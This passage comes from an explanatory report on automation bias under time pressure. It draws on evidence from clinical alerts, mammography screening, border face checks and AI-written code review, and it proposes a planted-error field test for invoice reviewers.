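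Hospital records show nearly the opposite pattern, in which clinicians who receive more automated advice accept less of it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug-safety alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. The alerts came from fixed rules, not from AI. Clinicians typically accepted 19% of the reminders, which suggested vaccines, tests and other routine care, and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

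Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, such as 14% instead of 20%. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference, but it is a poor measure of time pressure, because a doctor who works two frantic days a week can have fewer visits than one who works five calm days. The study compared clinicians' average acceptance rates, so it couldn't show whether the same doctor accepted fewer reminders on a busy afternoon.

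*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. That study relied partly on nurses' self-reports. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff named time pressure as one influence on alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts. They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other reason.

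Doctors may respond differently from participants in the experiments because agreeing creates more work for them. A participant who accepted the AI's answer could move on to the next student or alien, but a doctor who accepts a reminder has to order the test or discuss the vaccine. Dismissing the reminder takes one click. Hurried people in both settings may choose whatever ends the case soonest. If so, the effect of a long queue on the invoice reviewer would depend on whether confirming "high risk" closes the file or starts an investigation. This explanation comes from comparing very different studies, none of which tested it directly.

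Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to judge which ones were right, so their results don't show whether the extra overrides caused harm. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that clinicians may have good reason to override an alert, such as when it repeats an earlier one or when they already know of an exception.

### Mammograms and passport checks

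Breast screening is one of the few workplaces where missed errors often come to light. A cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms before the woman's next screening, and doctors then record it as an "interval cancer". *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the full results of Sweden's MASAI trial, which included 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

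Radiologists who worked with AI don't seem to have missed more cancers, although the confidence interval allows for up to 18% more. They also didn't dismiss suspicious images more readily. In the trial's interim analysis, they recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% under double reading.

This is reassuring about relying on AI in ordinary working conditions, but the trial didn't test time pressure, and the published results don't give the time per image or compare busy and quiet days. In the German screening programme, radiologists set their own pace, so they may have read images tagged normal quickly because they relied on the AI, rather than relying on it because they were reading quickly.

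Border control has time targets but no comparable record of errors. The 40 to 70 seconds per passenger that Hua and colleagues mention cover the whole encounter, not just the face comparison. Australia's target, according to the *Audit report of the 2024–25 annual performance statements Department of Home Affairs* (2025), is an average clearance time for air travellers no worse than the average over the two previous years. Every improvement therefore makes the next year's target harder. The department could not assure the auditors that its data for this target were complete and accurate.

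Even perfect data on clearance times would not show how often officers accept a wrong match. In the data, an impostor who gets through looks like any other cleared passenger, and an honest traveller whom the system wrongly rejects may appear only as a delay.

### Twice as much code to review

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from software development. Before a change to a program takes effect, a colleague usually reviews it, then approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. When an AI has written the change, approving it means accepting the AI's proposal. The colleague may also see a second AI's review comments before deciding.

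*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. Developers met it in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of changes were labeled as written by AI. The table compares the period before the increase with the end of the study.

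| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

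Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed capacity for careful checking, and the additional changes got a quick approval or no human review.

This fits the idea that people rely more on AI when they have more to get through, but other explanations are possible. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so company policy caused part of the fall in human review. Reviewers may also have approved changes without comment because an AI reviewer had already raised the points they would have made. And approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer barely looked, since a good change may not need any.

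Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-written changes more lightly than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer from first review to completion, but that time includes nights, meetings and waiting for replies, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

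Evidence from other software projects is similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that it came from a few people who submitted many AI-written changes. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said that AI-written changes had increased the volume they had to handle. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because they have too much to review, so workload probably explains some of the shift to automated review.

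### Why flat revert rates settle little

He and colleagues found that reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. That share might have risen if hurried reviewers were approving bad changes. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the share of changes that were not merged rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%.

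A stable revert rate is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it says little about how well people are checking. A revert happens only if a change has a defect, reviewers miss it, and someone later notices and chooses to undo the change. The revert rate due to defects is therefore

share of changes with a defect × share of defects missed in review × share of missed defects later undone

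The next table uses invented rates to show how differently these factors can combine.

| Situation | Changes with a defect | Defects missed in review | Missed defects later undone | Defects released, per 100 changes | Reverts, per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10% | 40% | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Hurried review of better code | 5% | 80% | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Hurried review, fewer defects undone | 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 8 | 1 |

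The revert rate is 1% in every row. In the second row, the share of defects that reviewers catch falls to a fifth, but the revert rate doesn't rise because the AI-written code is better. In the third, twice as many defects reach users, but busy developers revert a smaller share of them, perhaps because they repair the code instead or haven't noticed the problem yet.

The fall in human review also does not prove that checking became inadequate. If automated reviewers caught the defects that people used to catch, the company would still be in the first row, even though people did less of the checking.

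Bug fixes would be a useful second signal, but the evidence on them is unclear. He and colleagues estimate that the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times by the end of the study, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written changes went on to fix bugs in the same part of the company's code within a week. These developers did so more often than those who submitted other changes, but they also added new features more often, by nearly the same margin. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes.

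The company would need to know which of the reviewed changes contained errors to tell whether reviewers were catching fewer of them. None of the workplaces above recorded this alongside reviewers' time or workload, so the evidence linking time pressure to accepting wrong advice still comes mostly from experiments.

### How the experiments differ from real work

The next table gives the likely direction of each difference, and whether it rests on evidence or on reasoning.

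| Feature | In most of the experiments | In most workplaces | Likely effect at work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 8% to 42% of cases | Often rarer | People catch a smaller share of errors | Evidence |
| Expertise | Members of the public | Trained staff | People catch more errors, but hurry still costs accuracy | Evidence, mainly on faces |
| Stakes and liability | Small bonuses | Jobs, patients, lawsuits | Unclear | Mostly reasoning |
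| Feedback | Varied, sometimes immediate | Late, partial or none | Misplaced trust lasts longer | Reasoning |
| Length of exposure | Minutes or hours | Months or years | Unaided skill may decline | Limited evidence |
| Handling difficult cases | Fixed order, no referral | People can often postpone or escalate | Less harm, if they recognise difficult cases | Reasoning |
| Source of pressure | Often a limit per case | A queue or a shared deadline | Pressure may do more harm | Limited evidence |

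How often the AI is wrong may matter most. It was wrong on about 8% of the face pairs and on 42% of the students in the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Few employers would keep an AI that was wrong 42% of the time. Hua and colleagues cite two studies, one by Papesh and Goldinger and one of security professionals by Weatherford and colleagues, in which people often missed mismatched or fake identities when these were rare. If the same is true of AI errors, experiments with many errors overstate how well people would catch them at work.

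Fewer errors still mean less total harm. If an AI is wrong on 40 files in 100 and the invoice reviewer catches half of the errors, 20 get through. If it is wrong on 1 file in 100 and she catches only a fifth of the errors, an average of 0.8 get through per 100 files. Time pressure can lower her correction rate by at most 20 percentage points in the second case, compared with 50 in the first. Laboratory experiments with frequent AI errors could therefore underestimate the share of errors that people miss when they have enough time, and overestimate how much a deadline increases that share.

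Expertise helps only to a limited extent. According to Hua and colleagues, experienced professionals often match faces no better than novices, although specially trained facial examiners reliably do better. In one study they describe, both novices and examiners did worse when they saw faces for 2 seconds rather than 30. The pathologists' estimates also moved closer to the AI's under a countdown, even though the task was in their own field.

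Higher stakes could make people check more carefully. The veterinary radiologists seemed to be swayed less by the AI's flags on critical findings. But the effect depends on who bears the consequences of an error. A wrong PXDX denial cost the patient a few hundred dollars and had very little effect on the doctor who signed it. Liability could also make people more likely to follow the AI, because they may find it easier to defend an error the AI also made than one they made by overruling it. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that responsibility for AI-assisted decisions is spread among developers, the organisations that use the system and the people who operate it, which may give each person less reason to check.

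Feedback at work is usually poor. Radiologists may wait months or years to learn about a missed cancer, and an insurance reviewer hears mainly about the few denials that people appeal. If rejecting the AI's advice triggers a second look and following it closes the case, reviewers also tend to learn less about the advice they followed. Someone who accepts too much wrong advice could go on believing the AI is nearly always right.

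Most of the experiments were over within an hour. The face-matching experiment took people an average of 22 minutes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have changed. If skills decline, people catch fewer of the AI's errors, and deferring to the AI also becomes more sensible.

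Long exposure doesn't always change behaviour. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for months and found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped accepting them. But the experiments with alien patients suggested that people who have worked in a hurry may keep hurrying after the pressure ends.

Employees often have some choice about where to spend their time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes deserved most attention. This could protect against the worst errors, as could the rule that gives people more time when the AI is unsure, but both are less effective when the AI is confidently wrong. Escalating a difficult case may just move it to someone else's queue.

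A single deadline for a set of cases may be harder on people than a separate limit for each case. Hua and colleagues cite face-matching research in which an overall time limit reduced accuracy more than a strict limit per pair. In a queue, time lost on early cases also leaves less for later ones. In the joke-recommendation experiment, people were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly. Both findings suggest that experiments with a fixed time per case could understate the pressure of ordinary work, though neither shows that queues make people accept more wrong advice.

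### What the law says about reviewers' time

The legal rules on human review mostly describe its quality and do not specify how long it should take. California requires insurers to give each claim a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review lasting seconds could comply. Maryland expects insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating a case, and its regulator said that a doctor who only rubber-stamped a computer's output would have difficulty meeting that standard. Cigna customers cite the California rule and the 1.2 seconds in a lawsuit reported by The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

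Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, takes a similar approach. It names automation bias and requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can stay aware of it and can disregard or override the output. For some systems that identify people remotely, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but this isn't explicit in the text.

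Under rules like these, the time spent on a case serves as evidence of whether anyone reviewed it. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that no review took place, because nobody could read a patient's file that quickly. An average of 40 seconds would be much harder to challenge, even if careful checking took three minutes. The border target and Cigna's scorecards measure speed, so a reviewer can see at once when she is too slow, but not when she is too fast.

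### A field test with planted errors

An employer could test whether the laboratory results carry over by assigning caseloads at random and planting AI errors in cases where it already knows the right answer. Random assignment matters because busy periods differ from quiet ones in ways other than workload. For example, a surge of invoices before a holiday might come from unfamiliar suppliers and contain more fraud.

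Suppose a company has 50 people reviewing invoices in eight-hour days. Each week, it randomly assigns half of them 160 files a day, which allows three minutes per file, and the other half 240, which allows two. One file in every 100 is a test case with a wrong AI label, and some others are test cases with a correct one. The company hides the label on a random half of all files. Reviewers know that some files are tests but not which ones, and auditors reverse any harmful decision on a test case before it takes effect.

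Reviewers should be free to postpone or escalate files as usual, and the company should record when they do. If the AI's label takes effect when nobody reviews a file, the company should also count any planted error that nobody reaches by the end of the week as missed. Without that rule, a reviewer could appear to cope with the heavier load by leaving the hardest files untouched.

The planted errors need to resemble real ones. Reversing the AI's label on a clear-cut invoice would produce an error unusually easy to spot, as the reversed predictions in the student experiment probably were. Past invoices that the AI got wrong and an audit later corrected would be better. Planting errors in more than one in 100 invoices would produce results sooner, but reviewers might notice that the AI had become less reliable and check more carefully than usual.

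The hidden labels let the company tell different causes apart. If the heavier caseload lowers the correction rate by 10 points whether the label is visible or hidden, reviewers are checking less well in general, and the AI's label isn't making the effect of hurry worse. If the rate falls by 10 points only when the label is visible, hurry has made reviewers follow the AI more. The company could then use the reviewers' unaided accuracy under each caseload, and their handling of correct labels, to judge whether following it more was sensible.

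To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 60% to 50%, the company needs about 385 planted errors with visible labels under each caseload. The 25 people on the lighter load see a total of 40 planted errors a day, half with visible labels, so this would take about 19 working days. Detecting a 10-point difference between the fall with visible labels and the fall with hidden labels would take about twice as long, or eight weeks. Reviewers may also carry their pace over from one week to the next. Leaving out the first day after each change of caseload to allow for this would extend the test to about ten weeks, and longer still if some reviewers are much better than others at spotting errors.
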